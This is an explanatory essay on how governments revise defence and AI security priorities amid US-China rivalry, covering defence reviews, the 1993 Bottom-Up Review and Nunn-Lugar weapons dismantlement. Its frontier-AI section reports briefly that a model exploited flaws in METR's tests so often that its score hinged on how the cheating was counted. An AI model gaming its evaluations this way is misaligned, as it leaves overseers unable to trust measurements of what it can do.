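# How governments revise AI development and security priorities under renewed great-power rivalry

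## From one dominant power to several, and what a defence review does

No government can prepare for every danger, so each has to choose which threats to take seriously, what to fund and what to give up. Governments tend to keep these choices for years, then revise them when the balance among the major powers shifts. The United States rewrote its defence plans after the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and again in the late 2010s, after officials had concluded that China and Russia were serious rivals. In the 2020s, governments added advanced artificial intelligence to these decisions. Amid the rivalry between the United States and China, they began to restrict sales of AI chips, test the most capable models for dangerous abilities and include AI in defence budgets.

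### The unipolar period and its end

From the early 1990s to about 2014 the United States had no rival of comparable power. Political scientists call such a world unipolar, a world with two great powers bipolar, and one with three or more multipolar. The Cold War was bipolar. It ended after the Berlin Wall fell in November 1989, the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact military alliance disbanded in March 1991, and the Soviet Union dissolved that December. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States turned much of its attention to terrorist groups, especially al-Qaeda.

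In *Great Power Competition* (2024), the Congressional Research Service, which prepares background reports for members of Congress, dates the first signs of this period's end to 2006–2008 and says the situation had changed by 2014. The early signs are varied, and none directly measures national power. From 2006 on, the monitoring group Freedom House counted more countries losing freedom than gaining it each year. Vladimir Putin rejected the idea of a single dominant power in a speech in Munich in February 2007. Russia invaded Georgia in 2008 and faced few consequences, and the financial crisis that year persuaded many in China that America was in decline. The evidence for 2014 is stronger. Russia seized and annexed Crimea that March, the first such seizure of territory in Europe since the Second World War, and China had by then begun to press its claims in the South and East China Seas.

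The dates rely a good deal on hindsight. In the summary of *Renewed Great Power Competition* (2019), the service wrote only that observers had noticed a shift "particularly since late 2013". By July 2020, it had added the earlier signs to the summary, in *Renewed Great Power Competition* (2020). Official strategy also changed slowly. The Obama administration acknowledged the rivalry in June 2015 as one concern among several. The Trump administration made it the primary focus in December 2017 and in the defence strategy of January 2018, about a decade after the first signs. Americans commonly call the rivalry "great-power competition" or "strategic competition", the term the Biden administration used in its National Security Strategy of October 2022.

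Scholars still dispute whether unipolarity has ended. Brooks and Wohlforth (2023), in *The Myth of Multipolarity*, argue that the United States has become less dominant over twenty years but remains safely on top. Joshua Shifrinson, in a reply posted by CISSM, a security-studies centre at the University of Maryland, agrees that the United States is still the most powerful country but denies that this makes the world unipolar.

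Lind (2024) tried to settle the matter by measuring how strong a state had to be to count as a great power, using the countries that historians agree were great powers between 1820 and 1990. The threshold was lower than most people assume. Great powers often had a quarter or a third of the leading state's GDP, and the Soviet Union kept up the Cold War for decades with a GDP that peaked at about 44 per cent of America's. China easily meets the threshold. Japan and Germany have the economies but seem unlikely to build the militaries, while India and Russia come close on economic size but fall far short on military spending. Lind concludes that the world is bipolar, with America and China as the only great powers, a view she repeated in *The Multipolar Mirage* (2025).

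Much of this disagreement is about what to measure. Brooks and Wohlforth stress the gap between first and second place, while Lind asks how much power a challenger needs to sustain a serious contest. Both can be right, because the United States can lead while China is strong enough to fight it. Lind's question is more useful for military planning. Her answer fits poorly with the usual official view, though, since the Congressional Research Service describes a competition among three major powers, including Russia. Planners have good reason to keep considering Russia, because a nuclear-armed country can fall below Lind's threshold and still invade its neighbour.

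What officials believe matters at least as much here as who is right. Shortly after becoming secretary of state, Marco Rubio called unipolarity "an anomaly". In *The Unipolar Delusion*, Gvalia and Lebanidze (2026) accept that Washington's rhetoric has changed but argue that its conduct has not caught up. Their main example is the war on Iran that began in February 2026, during which the United States moved missile defences from South Korea to the Gulf and drew down stocks of cruise missiles earmarked for the Pacific. They are arguing for restraint, and one war does not establish a pattern, but the example is a good reason to check any declared priority against where the weapons and money went.

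### What a defence review does

A defence review is a formal reassessment of threats, strategy, forces and budgets, and governments usually publish at least part of it. In principle, officials first decide what threatens the country, then choose a strategy to deal with it, work out which forces the strategy needs, and estimate what those forces will cost.

American policy towards Europe and Asia shows how a strategic goal shapes forces and budgets. For decades US policymakers have wanted to stop any single state from dominating a region of Eurasia. According to the Congressional Research Service, this goal rests on the judgements that such a state would be strong enough to threaten vital American interests and that its neighbours could not reliably stop it alone. The resulting strategy requires a military that can cross an ocean and fight a large war on the far side. That is why the United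 States has long-range bombers, refuelling tankers, aircraft carriers and nuclear-powered attack submarines, and its defence budget has to cover them. Policymakers who rejected either judgement could choose a very different force.

Governments usually decide what forces a strategy requires by using a force-planning standard, which sets the number and kind of simultaneous or overlapping wars that a military must be large enough to fight. For most of the unipolar period, the American standard was roughly to beat Iraq or Iran while still being able to take on North Korea. The Pentagon adopted it in the Bottom-Up Review of 1993. The ability to fight two wars was meant to discourage a second enemy from taking advantage of the first war. Even a one-sentence standard can change the defence budget a great deal, because a second war needs its own troops, ships and aircraft.

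By 2018 the Pentagon had changed the opponents in its planning standard. It now planned to defeat one great power while deterring, but not necessarily defeating, an enemy elsewhere. Admiral Michael Gilday, then head of the US Navy, told senators in May 2022 that the force could fight one conflict and keep a second adversary in check, but could not handle two all-out wars. A commission set up by Congress thought this standard inadequate and in July 2024 proposed planning for several theatres at once.

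Real reviews do not follow the one-way chain neatly. Sometimes the budget comes first. The historian Hal Brands, whom the service quotes, writes that the two-war standard eroded after 2011 because spending cuts made it harder to sustain, before Russia's seizure of Crimea had changed views of the threat. Sometimes the public text leaves out a link. Mark Cancian, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, could not tell from the published 2022 defence strategy how the administration was sizing its forces, though he allowed that the classified version might explain it. Forces also change slowly even when the reasoning is complete. Congress's auditors found in June 2024 that major weapon programmes that had yet to deliver anything usable were scheduled to take more than ten years, on average, to do so.

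### What rivalry pushed forward, and what it pushed back

The Congressional Research Service lists fourteen topics that competition with China and Russia has made more prominent in American defence debate. Some concern where forces go, including worldwide bases and deployments, American and allied strength in the Indo-Pacific, and NATO's strength in Europe. Others concern how to fight a major war, including nuclear deterrence, new ways of operating with more dispersed forces and more unmanned vehicles, and "high-end" conventional warfare, meaning large, technologically sophisticated fighting against an enemy with similar equipment. Several industrial topics cover keeping a lead in weapon technology, getting new weapons into service faster, replacing losses in a long war, and reducing dependence on Chinese and Russian parts. The rest are grand strategy, the force-planning standard, the organisation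 of the Pentagon, and responses to "grey-zone" tactics, or coercion that stays below the level likely to bring a military reply.

In 2019 the Congressional Research Service listed ten defence topics. The four added since then are the force-planning standard, Pentagon organisation, global deployments and the Indo-Pacific. This suggests that the debate is moving from identifying rivals to the harder problem of dividing a limited force between them.

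According to the service, the capacity to replace losses in a long war was not a major planning concern in the 20 to 25 years after the Cold War. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Western effort to arm Kyiv showed how quickly a modern war uses up precision weapons and how little spare factory capacity there was to make more.

Counterterrorism and American operations in the Middle East had been closer to the centre of the debate since 2001. The Congressional Research Service now describes them as less prominent but still present, and the Iran war of 2026 confirms that they remain part of the debate. All of this records what officials, legislators and analysts were discussing. It is weaker evidence about spending, because a topic can rise a long way up the agenda before it is funded.

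AI has a modest place in this account. It is one of several military technologies that the Pentagon was funding to keep its lead, along with hypersonic missiles, directed-energy weapons, biotechnology and quantum technology. In its 2022 strategy, the Pentagon even planned to be a "fast-follower" in AI, reasoning that commercial markets were already driving the work.

### Frontier AI at the end of 2026

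The AI systems that have since drawn governments' attention came out of those commercial markets. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the term covers different systems from one year to the next. A model has a dangerous capability if it can do something that could cause severe harm, such as carry out advanced cyberattacks or help someone make a biological weapon, whether or not anyone has used it that way.

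By late 2026 the best models could break into a well-defended simulated company network without human help. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that these two OpenAI models took over its hardest test network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. In April AISI had reported the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network; the network in the December report had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a router error gave the models a better starting position than AISI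 intended. The evidence on other kinds of work is thinner. METR, an American non-profit that measures what models can do, reported on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that the abilities most useful for AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures second-hand: recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, though the models still fall short of people on work that calls for judgement.

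Results like these are hard to turn into a threat assessment. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the December test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but still urged organisations to strengthen their defences quickly. Models can also distort results by exploiting flaws in the tests. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model did this so often that its score depended heavily on how the evaluators treated the cheating.

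AI agents look less capable in everyday work than in tests. They complete 35 per cent of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, according to OpenAI figures for its own agents, reported by the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes such data as evidence that forecasts based on benchmarks badly overestimate what AI can do in practice. He has a point about research work, but the data are less reassuring about cyberattacks, where an attacker may need to succeed only once. OpenAI's figure has also risen from 13 per cent in March.

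For competing governments, how widely these abilities spread matters as well as how advanced they become. AISI found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, matched the cyber skills of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. It is hard to plan for a technical lead of about half a year in the same cycle as a ten-year weapon programme.

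### Four questions for each case

A defence review, a ban on chip sales and a new testing institute are different kinds of decision. Four questions make them comparable.

1. What did officials judge to have changed? The answer has to be their estimate at the time, including the parts that later proved wrong.
2. What did they decide? A new force-planning standard, a legal rule or a new public body counts. A new phrase in a speech doesn't, at least by itself.
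3. Where did the money go? Requests, authorisations and actual spending can differ widely, and labels mislead. When the Pentagon assembled its Pacific Deterrence Initiative to strengthen American forces against China, some of the items were existing programmes under a new heading, as the Congressional Research Service points out.
4. What did they drop? Officials seldom announce this plainly. In the 2022 strategy the Pentagon wrote that it would "accept measured risk" while remaining vigilant about North Korea, Iran and violent extremists. Anyone looking for what has lost its place has to read phrases like that one closely, and then check the budget.

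## The Bottom-Up Review of 1993

The Bottom-Up Review was the Clinton administration's attempt to decide what military the United States needed after the Soviet Union collapsed. Les Aspin, Clinton's first secretary of defence, began it in March 1993 and published the results that October. The force he chose, with a few later cuts, was roughly the one the country still had at the turn of the century. The Pentagon had already rewritten its plans once since the Cold War, and Aspin, then a congressman, had spent the early months of 1992 attacking the new plans.

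### Powell's Base Force

The earlier plan was the work of General Colin Powell, who became chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military post, in autumn 1989. *The History and Politics of Defense Reviews* (Cohen, 2018) describes two pressures on him. Powell expected the Soviet Union to cut its defence budget by 40 per cent, halve its troops and leave Eastern Europe. At home, staff in Congress and the White House budget office had been discussing a defence cut of up to 25 per cent since autumn 1988, a year before the Berlin Wall fell. Powell wanted to make the first proposal, for a smaller force that he could justify. He called it the Base Force because he meant it as the minimum a superpower could safely keep.

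Powell's method was close to capability-based planning, in which planners decide what a force must be able to do without specifying whom it will fight. He sorted the military into four packages. Strategic forces would deter nuclear attack, Atlantic and Pacific forces would keep an American presence in those regions, and contingency forces would respond to sudden crises. According to Larson, Orletsky and Leuschner's RAND study *Balancing Strategy, Forces, and Resources* (2001), Powell's planners based the total size of the force on the abilities needed against regional threats and did not require it to fight two major wars at once.

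The heads of the four armed services opposed the cuts, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Base Force* (2000). Dick Cheney, then secretary of defence, resisted them until June 1990, when he was sure he could reverse them. President George H. W. Bush announced the plan on 2 August, the day Iraq invaded Kuwait. In the Joint Chiefs' official history, *The Development of the Base Force*, Jaffe calls the plan the first major shift in national military strategy since the late 1940s.

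The plan would shrink the force by about a quarter from its 1990 level. Powell's planners had assumed that the long-term budget would fall by only 10 per cent. That October the administration and Congress agreed on cuts of about 25 per cent, and the Pentagon made up much of the difference by cutting spending on future weapons. Plans were therefore already starting to exceed funding, a problem that would continue in the 1993 review.

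### Aspin counts the threats

Aspin chaired the House Armed Services Committee, which oversees the Pentagon. He had been a Pentagon analyst in the 1960s and, by all accounts, loved the subject. According to the Congressional Research Service, he and his committee staff published four papers in early 1992. The first, on 6 January, called for a new basis for American forces. The second, on 24 January, proposed a method for sizing them, and the third, on 12 February, covered the defence industry. The fourth, on 25 February, described four possible forces, which Aspin defended before the House Budget Committee the same day.

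His complaint was that Powell had merely subtracted from the Cold War military. Aspin wanted to build up from nothing by threat-based planning, which sizes forces against named opponents. The arithmetic, as set out in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Base Force Meets Option C* (1992), went like this. He first listed six jobs for which Americans might want armed forces:

- defeating aggressive regional powers
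- preventing more countries from getting nuclear and similar weapons
- counterterrorism
- stopping drug smugglers
- peacekeeping
- relief work for civilians

He then used a scale from the Congressional Budget Office, which analyses costs for Congress. Iraq before the 1991 Gulf War counted as 1.0 on this scale, and North Korea scored 0.6 on land and 2.6 in the air.

As Aspin more or less admitted, the scale measured only the size and make-up of forces, not how well they could fight. To correct for this, he added a second unit, the "Desert Storm Equivalent", named after the American campaign against Iraq. It was the part of the 1991 force that he thought had actually mattered: six heavy Army divisions and a light one, a Marine division ashore and more than a brigade at sea, 24 Air Force fighter squadrons, 70 heavy bombers, and two aircraft carriers with their escorts, rising to four.

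Aspin's preferred force, Option C, could fight a war like Desert Storm, a Korea-sized war and something like the 1989 invasion of Panama, with capacity left for relief missions. It had three fewer Army divisions, eight fewer air wings and 233,000 fewer people than the Base Force. It also had 110 or 120 fewer ships; the magazine has printed both figures. Aspin expected to save $48 billion over five years, about 3.4 per cent of the Bush administration's request.

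General Merrill McPeak, head of the Air Force, replied that the United States had sent 33 fighter squadrons to the Gulf and its allies another 24. He called Aspin's version "Desert Drizzle". Aspin answered that the Pentagon's classified scenarios proved McPeak wrong, a claim outsiders could not check. The sums were less exact than they looked, because they depended on a judgement about which parts of the last war's force had been necessary and on the next war resembling that one, in which Iraq had given the coalition five months to assemble before the fighting began.

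Powell's and Aspin's methods were more alike than either man liked to admit. Powell told senators that he could derive the Base Force by adding together a Desert Storm-sized force, the troops in Korea and Europe, and some reserve at home. A leaked Pentagon paper contained seven war scenarios, including an Iraqi attack on Kuwait and Saudi Arabia and a Russian attack on Poland. Aspin concluded that the Pentagon was using threat analysis in private while rejecting it in public, but Powell called the scenarios a war-gaming exercise.

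Aspin and Powell disagreed about how to justify a military to the public. Aspin thought taxpayers would pay only for forces clearly linked to a danger they could name. Powell wanted a minimum force that would outlast any particular enemy. Under Aspin's approach, a force loses its justification when its enemy collapses. With Powell's, it's hard to say what evidence would show that the minimum is too high.

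### A budget in March, a strategy by October

Aspin advised Clinton's campaign and became secretary of defence in January 1993. On 27 March he announced a five-year budget that was $131.7 billion below Bush's last plan. He did not yet know what force the money would buy. A "Bottom-Up Review" would determine that, and he told reporters that for the moment the administration was "kind of treading water". *The Legacy of the Bottom-Up Review* (2003), which gives this account, is openly hostile and appeared in Air & Space Forces Magazine, which belongs to an association that supports the Air Force. However, the sequence is not really in doubt, because Aspin's own *Report on the Bottom-Up Review* (1993) took the president's April 1993 budget as its target.

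John Deutch, a senior Pentagon official, led the steering committee, and Frank Wisner, from the Pentagon's policy office, ran the staff work. Civilians, the Joint Staff and all the services took part. Powell, still chairman of the Joint Chiefs, helped run the review, although Defense Secretary Les Aspin wanted to replace the Base Force, which Powell had designed.

Over the summer the staff considered a cheaper strategy called "win-hold-win", in which American forces would win one regional war while holding off the enemy in a second, then move to the second and win that too. When the idea leaked, critics renamed it "win-hold-oops", and members of Congress and allied governments objected. Aspin dropped it within weeks and announced that the United States must be able to win two regional wars that began at almost the same time. In the report he wrote that the reviewers had made this decision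 early in the process, although the staff had still been considering win-hold-win that summer.

### Which dangers were new

Aspin sorted the threats into four groups and labelled all of them new.

- **Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.** At least twenty countries beyond the five declared nuclear powers had such weapons or wanted them. Russia still had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads, and several thousand strategic weapons sat in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus.
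- **Regional dangers.** The main one was a large invasion by a state such as Iraq or North Korea. The group also took in ethnic and religious wars, state-sponsored terrorism, the subversion of friendly governments and drug trafficking.
- **Threats to democracy.** Reform might fail in Russia and Eastern Europe, and nationalist dictatorships might follow.
- **Economic dangers.** Aspin meant federal debt, slow growth, too few new jobs, the trade deficit and reliance on imported oil.

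Some of these dangers had not existed a few years earlier. Until 1991 nobody had to worry about who controlled Soviet warheads in an independent Ukraine, or whether Russian democracy would survive. Powell had already made regional aggression the basis of the Base Force, and Aspin himself dated that problem to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. Terrorism, drug smuggling and the trade deficit were older still and had only moved up the list.

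Aspin called the economic group "perhaps most important". It was an odd inclusion in a defence review, because the armed forces have little influence over a budget deficit. But it served a purpose, because if debt was a security threat, a smaller defence budget could count as a contribution to security.

Neither of the two wars that Aspin's planners studied most closely involved a great power. Aspin wanted to keep the means to rebuild a larger military only as a hedge against the return of an authoritarian Russia.

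### How one scenario became a two-war force

The planners assumed that a typical opponent, a hostile regional power, could field up to 750,000 troops, 2,000 to 4,000 tanks, 500 to 1,000 combat aircraft and 100 to 1,000 Scud-type ballistic missiles. In one of their two scenarios, a rearmed Iraq attacked Kuwait and Saudi Arabia, and in the other, North Korea attacked South Korea. Both began with an armoured invasion of a weaker neighbour, at short notice, while most American forces were still at home.

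Aspin described these scenarios as yardsticks rather than predictions, and observed that Americans usually deter the wars they plan for and end up fighting others. He justified relying on the scenarios by arguing that they involved demands typical of many possible wars.

The planners divided each war into four phases. American and allied forces would stop the invasion, build up their strength while wearing down the enemy's, counterattack, and leave a smaller force behind to keep the peace. The planners cared most about the first phase, because retaking ground lost in the opening days would require more troops and lead to more deaths.

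Working through the phases gave them a "building block", the force needed to win one such war:

- four to five Army divisions
- four to five Marine brigades
- ten Air Force fighter wings
- 100 heavy bombers
- four to five aircraft carriers with their escorts
- special operations forces

The planners next had to decide how many blocks the country might need at once, so they compared four forces. The smallest had eight active Army divisions and could win one war at a time. The second could win one war while holding off an enemy in another. The third, which Aspin chose, could win two wars that began almost together. The fourth could do that and also run a smaller operation.

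He argued that a two-war force would discourage a second aggressor and also guard against a single enemy that turned out to be much stronger than expected. He rejected the largest force because it would use up the savings that voters expected from the end of the Cold War and add only a little strength.

Aspin's comparison of the four forces also contains the best evidence against him. The win-and-hold force and the two-war force both had ten active Army divisions, five active Marine brigades, and 13 active and seven reserve fighter wings. The two-war force added one active carrier and another in reserve, and it replaced six reserve divisions with 15 better-prepared reserve brigades. For the rest of the added capability, Aspin relied on storing heavy equipment nearer to likely battlefields, buying more transport ships and aircraft, and acquiring better anti-tank weapons.

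Larson and colleagues likewise read the change as raising the standard from one war and a holding action to two wars while leaving the planned forces largely as they were. Air & Space Forces Magazine adds that the Joint Staff had first estimated that two simultaneous wars would require 24 fighter wings. The published report instead listed 24 wings under the fourth option, which Aspin rejected.

The plan was tight. Doubling the building block gives the force needed for two wars, which is 20 fighter wings and 200 heavy bombers. The planned force had at most 184 bombers, and it had 20 fighter wings only if every reserve wing went to war. Aspin meant to cover some of the shortage by moving scarce aircraft, such as the B-2 bomber and the F-117 stealth attack plane, from the first war to the second. He also accepted that the country could not mount a sizeable peacekeeping operation during two wars.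 The planners estimated that one such operation would need about 50,000 people from the same units.

### What the cuts came to

The Base Force figures in the table come from Cohen and the rest from Aspin. The budget row shows budget authority, the legal permission to commit money, which may be spent over several years.

| | Base Force and Bush programme | Bottom-Up Review, planned for 1999 |
|---|---|---|
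| Active Army divisions | 12 | 10 |
| Reserve Army divisions | 8 | 5 or more |
| Navy ships | 451 | 346 |
| Aircraft carriers | 12 | 11, plus 1 reserve and training carrier |
| Active Air Force fighter wings | 15 | 13 |
| Reserve Air Force fighter wings | 11 | 7 |
| Budget authority, fiscal years 1995–99 | $1,325 billion | $1,234 billion, against a target of $1,221 billion |

The Navy would lose nearly a quarter of its planned ships. Ten carriers would have been enough for two wars, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The rest were meant to keep American ships visible overseas in peacetime. The whole military would be about a third smaller than in 1990, before the Base Force.

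The size of the budget cut depends on the baseline. Measured against the 1990 budget agreement, it was $245.2 billion. Bush had already proposed $113.5 billion of that in his last budget, in January 1993, and Aspin added the remaining $131.7 billion in March.

The review uses a third figure, $104 billion, or about 8 per cent. It covers fiscal years 1995 to 1999 and starts from a corrected version of Bush's programme. The Pentagon had updated the economic assumptions, allowed for a reduction in federal pay, and included the cost findings of a panel under the analyst Philip Odeen. The $131.7 billion and the $104 billion therefore have different starting points, and neither is a correction of the other. They were easy to confuse even then, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Bottom-Down Review* (1993) gives $104 billion as the size of the March cut.

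The plan Aspin published fell $13 billion short of the $104 billion in savings needed to meet its target. It saved $24 billion by shrinking the forces, $19 billion on bases, headquarters and civilian staff, $21 billion on missile defence, and $32 billion on other weapons and investment. It also added $5 billion for new initiatives, including peacekeeping and help with securing former Soviet weapons, which reduced the net savings to $91 billion.

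### Did the budget come first?

Many critics thought Aspin had set the budget first and then looked for a strategy to fit it. Sam Nunn, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, said the March figures had been "grabbed out of the air". Aspin invited more criticism at the end of October, when he announced a separate review of nuclear forces and explained that the numbers should be derived from policy.

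Aspin denied the charge. He wrote that the review had been "driven primarily" by what made the best strategy, though it could not ignore economic realities, and that the staff had compared the cost with the president's target only at the end. Cohen also reports the more sympathetic view of Aspin's supporters. They saw him as a pro-defence Democrat who had backed the Reagan build-up and the Gulf War, and who wanted to make the strongest case for military spending that a cost-cutting administration would accept.

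The $13 billion gap gives Aspin some support. If the budget had dictated everything, the reviewers could have chosen a cheaper force or kept win-hold-win. But he weakened his case by sending the staff back to find the missing money without changing the target. The budget seems to have set the limits, and the reviewers chose within them on strategic grounds, which is common in government. Aspin's mistake was to promise a force that could fight two wars when his limits allowed for something closer to one and a half.

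Other critics disagreed about what was wrong. The conservative Heritage Foundation called the plan "fatally flawed" in September 1993, after the force numbers came out but before the full report, and objected to its emphasis on peace enforcement. David Isenberg of the libertarian Cato Institute called it "fraudulent" the following April, arguing that it exaggerated threats to protect the Pentagon's budget. The defence analyst John Gordon later argued that the review had no real new concepts and kept a smaller version of the Cold War military, the same criticism Aspin had made of Powell.

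The complaints about cost are more persuasive, since they came from several sources and could be checked. Ike Skelton, a Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, said the two-war claim failed "simple, third-grade arithmetic". Nunn found that the plan omitted $23 billion in legally required pay rises. The analyst Anthony Cordesman reported that senior budget officials privately put the shortfall through 1999 at $100 billion or more. By August 1994, according to the *Los Angeles Times*, even the Pentagon's new leaders had little enthusiasm for the review.

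In October 1993 Somali fighters killed 18 American soldiers in Mogadishu. Aspin, who had earlier refused a request for armoured vehicles there, took much of the blame and resigned in December.

### The gap RAND measured

The review had treated missions like the one in Somalia as a minor matter. Its planners assumed that a force built for two large wars could also handle peacekeeping and relief work, known in military planning as "lesser-included cases". Larson and colleagues compared the Base Force, the Bottom-Up Review and the next major review, in 1997, and found that all three relied on this assumption and that it failed each time. From 1993 to 1998 the smaller missions were frequent, large and long. By some accounts they tied up as many forces as one of the two large wars would have needed.

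The savings also fell far short. Larson and colleagues put them at about $15 billion over fiscal years 1994 to 1999, compared with the $104 billion the Pentagon had announced. Some officials had reportedly expected only $17 billion all along. Programmes cost more than planned, and the military closed bases more slowly than it cut units. The Pentagon repeatedly used money set aside for new weapons to pay for current operations. Aspin had promised to avoid a "bow wave", a pile-up of bills for new equipment in later years, but spending on modernisation fell well below his plan. Some of the transport improvements that the two-war promise depended on were still missing in 1999.

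These findings suggest that the simplest version of the criticism is incomplete. If the Pentagon saved only $15 billion, it must have spent far more than Aspin had planned, and it was still short. A bigger budget in March 1993 would have helped, but the strategy also required too much of the force.

RAND concluded that strategy, forces and resources had drifted further apart through the decade. It wanted the next review to work out what its strategy would really cost and how often it would send troops abroad. It also suggested that planners write down their main assumptions and decide in advance which events would show them to be wrong. The Pentagon had not identified such events in 1993, and Congress did not begin to repair the budget until fiscal year 2000, when it approved the first of what became $112 billion in additions.

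### From one review to a routine

Congress contributed to the reassessment well before the Bottom-Up Review began. In the early 1990s, the House and Senate armed services committees used their hearings and annual defence bills to argue over what should replace the Soviet threat. Individual members published rival plans. Senator John McCain wrote a 32-page paper on missions, forces and weapons in November 1991. In 1992 Nunn proposed cutting $85 billion over five years and George Mitchell, the Senate majority leader, proposed $100 billion, while Representative Ronald Dellums wanted to cut $400 billion over four. The Congressional Research Service judges that Aspin's effort was perhaps the most extensive by any single member, and it later helped shape his own review.

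Legislators were less helpful when cuts affected their own states. They repeatedly blocked reductions in the National Guard and reserves, and in March 1992 Cheney had to send them a list of 830 units he wanted to shrink or close. Powell told senators that he had planned from the bottom up but could not ignore limits set from above, such as Congress's refusal to let him cut the reserves.

In 1996 Congress made such a review a legal duty, ordering the Pentagon to examine strategy, forces, modernisation, bases and budgets together in a Quadrennial Defense Review. It then required one about every four years. The first, in 1997, kept the two-war standard and a flat budget of about $250 billion a year. Its savings came mainly from cutting personnel, including 60,000 active troops and 80,000 civilians. The two-war standard formally lasted until September 2001, when the Pentagon replaced it with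 one that Air & Space Forces Magazine considered at least as demanding.

More reviews followed in 2001, 2006, 2010 and 2014. The Congressional Research Service's *Quadrennial Defense Review 2010* describes a gradual move away from planning for smaller versions of Cold War battles. But RAND's *Defense Planning in a Time of Conflict*, which covers four of the later reviews, finds that American defence strategy was in much the same state at the end of the period as at the start.

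Cohen plausibly explains why the later reviews changed so little. A review tends to matter when the secretary of defence cares about it, when a new administration wants to signal a change of course, and when a budget cut forces people to choose. All three conditions held under Aspin in 1993. Once the review became routine, hundreds of officials took part, each with something to protect. Michèle Flournoy, who had run Pentagon policy under Obama, told senators in December 2015 that the usual product was "a lovely coffee table book" listing everything that was important. By then Congress had renamed the review the Defense Strategy Review, and the process ended in 2016.

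## Nuclear and biological weapons programmes after 1991

The Bottom-Up Review sized American forces for wars against countries like Iraq and North Korea. The weapons that could destroy the United States were still in the former Soviet Union. *Annual Report to the President and the Congress* (Aspin, 1994) described the old danger as a full nuclear exchange with Moscow and the new one as a handful of weapons reaching a hostile state or a terrorist group. In this respect, a weak Russia worried Washington more than a strong one. Over the next few years, the United States paid to dismantle much of the former Soviet arsenal. It also stopped testing its own warheads and shifted missile defence funding from protecting the American homeland to protecting troops overseas.

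### Defence money for Soviet weapons

In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow. The coup failed, but it left members of Congress wondering who would control tens of thousands of nuclear weapons if the country fell apart. That November Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican, attached an amendment to a bill implementing a European arms treaty. The amendment let the Pentagon use up to $400 million of its own budget to help the Soviet Union, or whatever replaced it, destroy nuclear and chemical weapons, move them safely and keep them from spreading. The programme became known as Cooperative Threat Reduction, or Nunn–Lugar.

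Supporters had to justify spending defence money on a recent enemy. Nunn argued, in remarks quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction*, that the world was about to see either the greatest destruction of nuclear weapons in history or the greatest spread of them. Deterrence was little use against a stolen warhead or an unpaid physicist who took a job abroad. Aspin warned that if the successor states failed to dismantle their weapons, the United States might have to spend much more to deter or defend against them. William Perry, who succeeded him as secretary of defence, called the programme "defense by other means".

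A country could receive this help only if the US president certified that it was committed to its arms control obligations, paid part of the cost, respected human rights and was not modernising its forces beyond its legitimate needs. It also had to help Americans verify the destruction they were paying for.

Projects were slow to start. By October 1993 the Pentagon had told Congress how it meant to use nearly all of the first $800 million, but projects under way accounted for only about $420 million. Some did not deal with weapons directly. For example, the Pentagon committed $20 million to converting Russian defence plants to make prefabricated houses, the first of which were meant for officers leaving the missile forces.

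The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which manages the Pentagon's share of the work, kept a running count. Its *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013) lists these totals for May 2013, just before the main agreement with Russia expired.

| | Completed by May 2013 | Target for 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear warheads deactivated | 7,616 | 9,265 |
| Intercontinental missiles destroyed | 926 | 1,288 |
| Missile silos eliminated | 498 | 652 |
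| Mobile missile launchers destroyed | 197 | 359 |
| Submarine-launched missiles eliminated | 695 | 748 |
| Missile submarines destroyed | 33 | 40 |
| Bombers eliminated | 155 | 155 |
| Nuclear test tunnels and holes sealed | 194 | 194 |
| Chemical weapons agent destroyed, tonnes | 4,128 | 5,477 |

A deactivated warhead has been taken off its missile or aircraft but may stay in storage for years, so the first row is weaker evidence of disarmament than the others. Nunn–Lugar did not achieve all of this alone, since Moscow had already promised many of the cuts in START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. But Russia lacked money, and Aspin saw the programme as a way to get the pledges carried out. The programme also helped with the most urgent political problem, the warheads left in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. Aspin noted that a nuclear-armed Ukraine would have been the third-largest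 nuclear power. All three countries had sent their warheads to Russia by the end of 1996.

By fiscal year 2013, several American agencies were spending a combined total of about $1.65 billion a year on threat reduction worldwide. The Department of Energy had received around $6.4 billion over two decades to guard nuclear material. It also worked to shut down Russia's remaining plutonium-producing reactors by replacing them with fossil-fuel plants, according to the Congressional Research Service (2009).

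By then the programme's purpose had shifted towards counterterrorism. Experts told Congress in 1996 that badly guarded Russian sites could supply terrorists, and after September 2001 the Bush administration treated the programme as part of its campaign against terrorism. Legislators were slower to allow spending outside the former Soviet Union. The House blocked Lugar's first attempt to permit it, and the Pentagon did not use the new authority until 2004, when it helped Albania get rid of chemical weapons.

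### What outsiders learned about Soviet biological weapons

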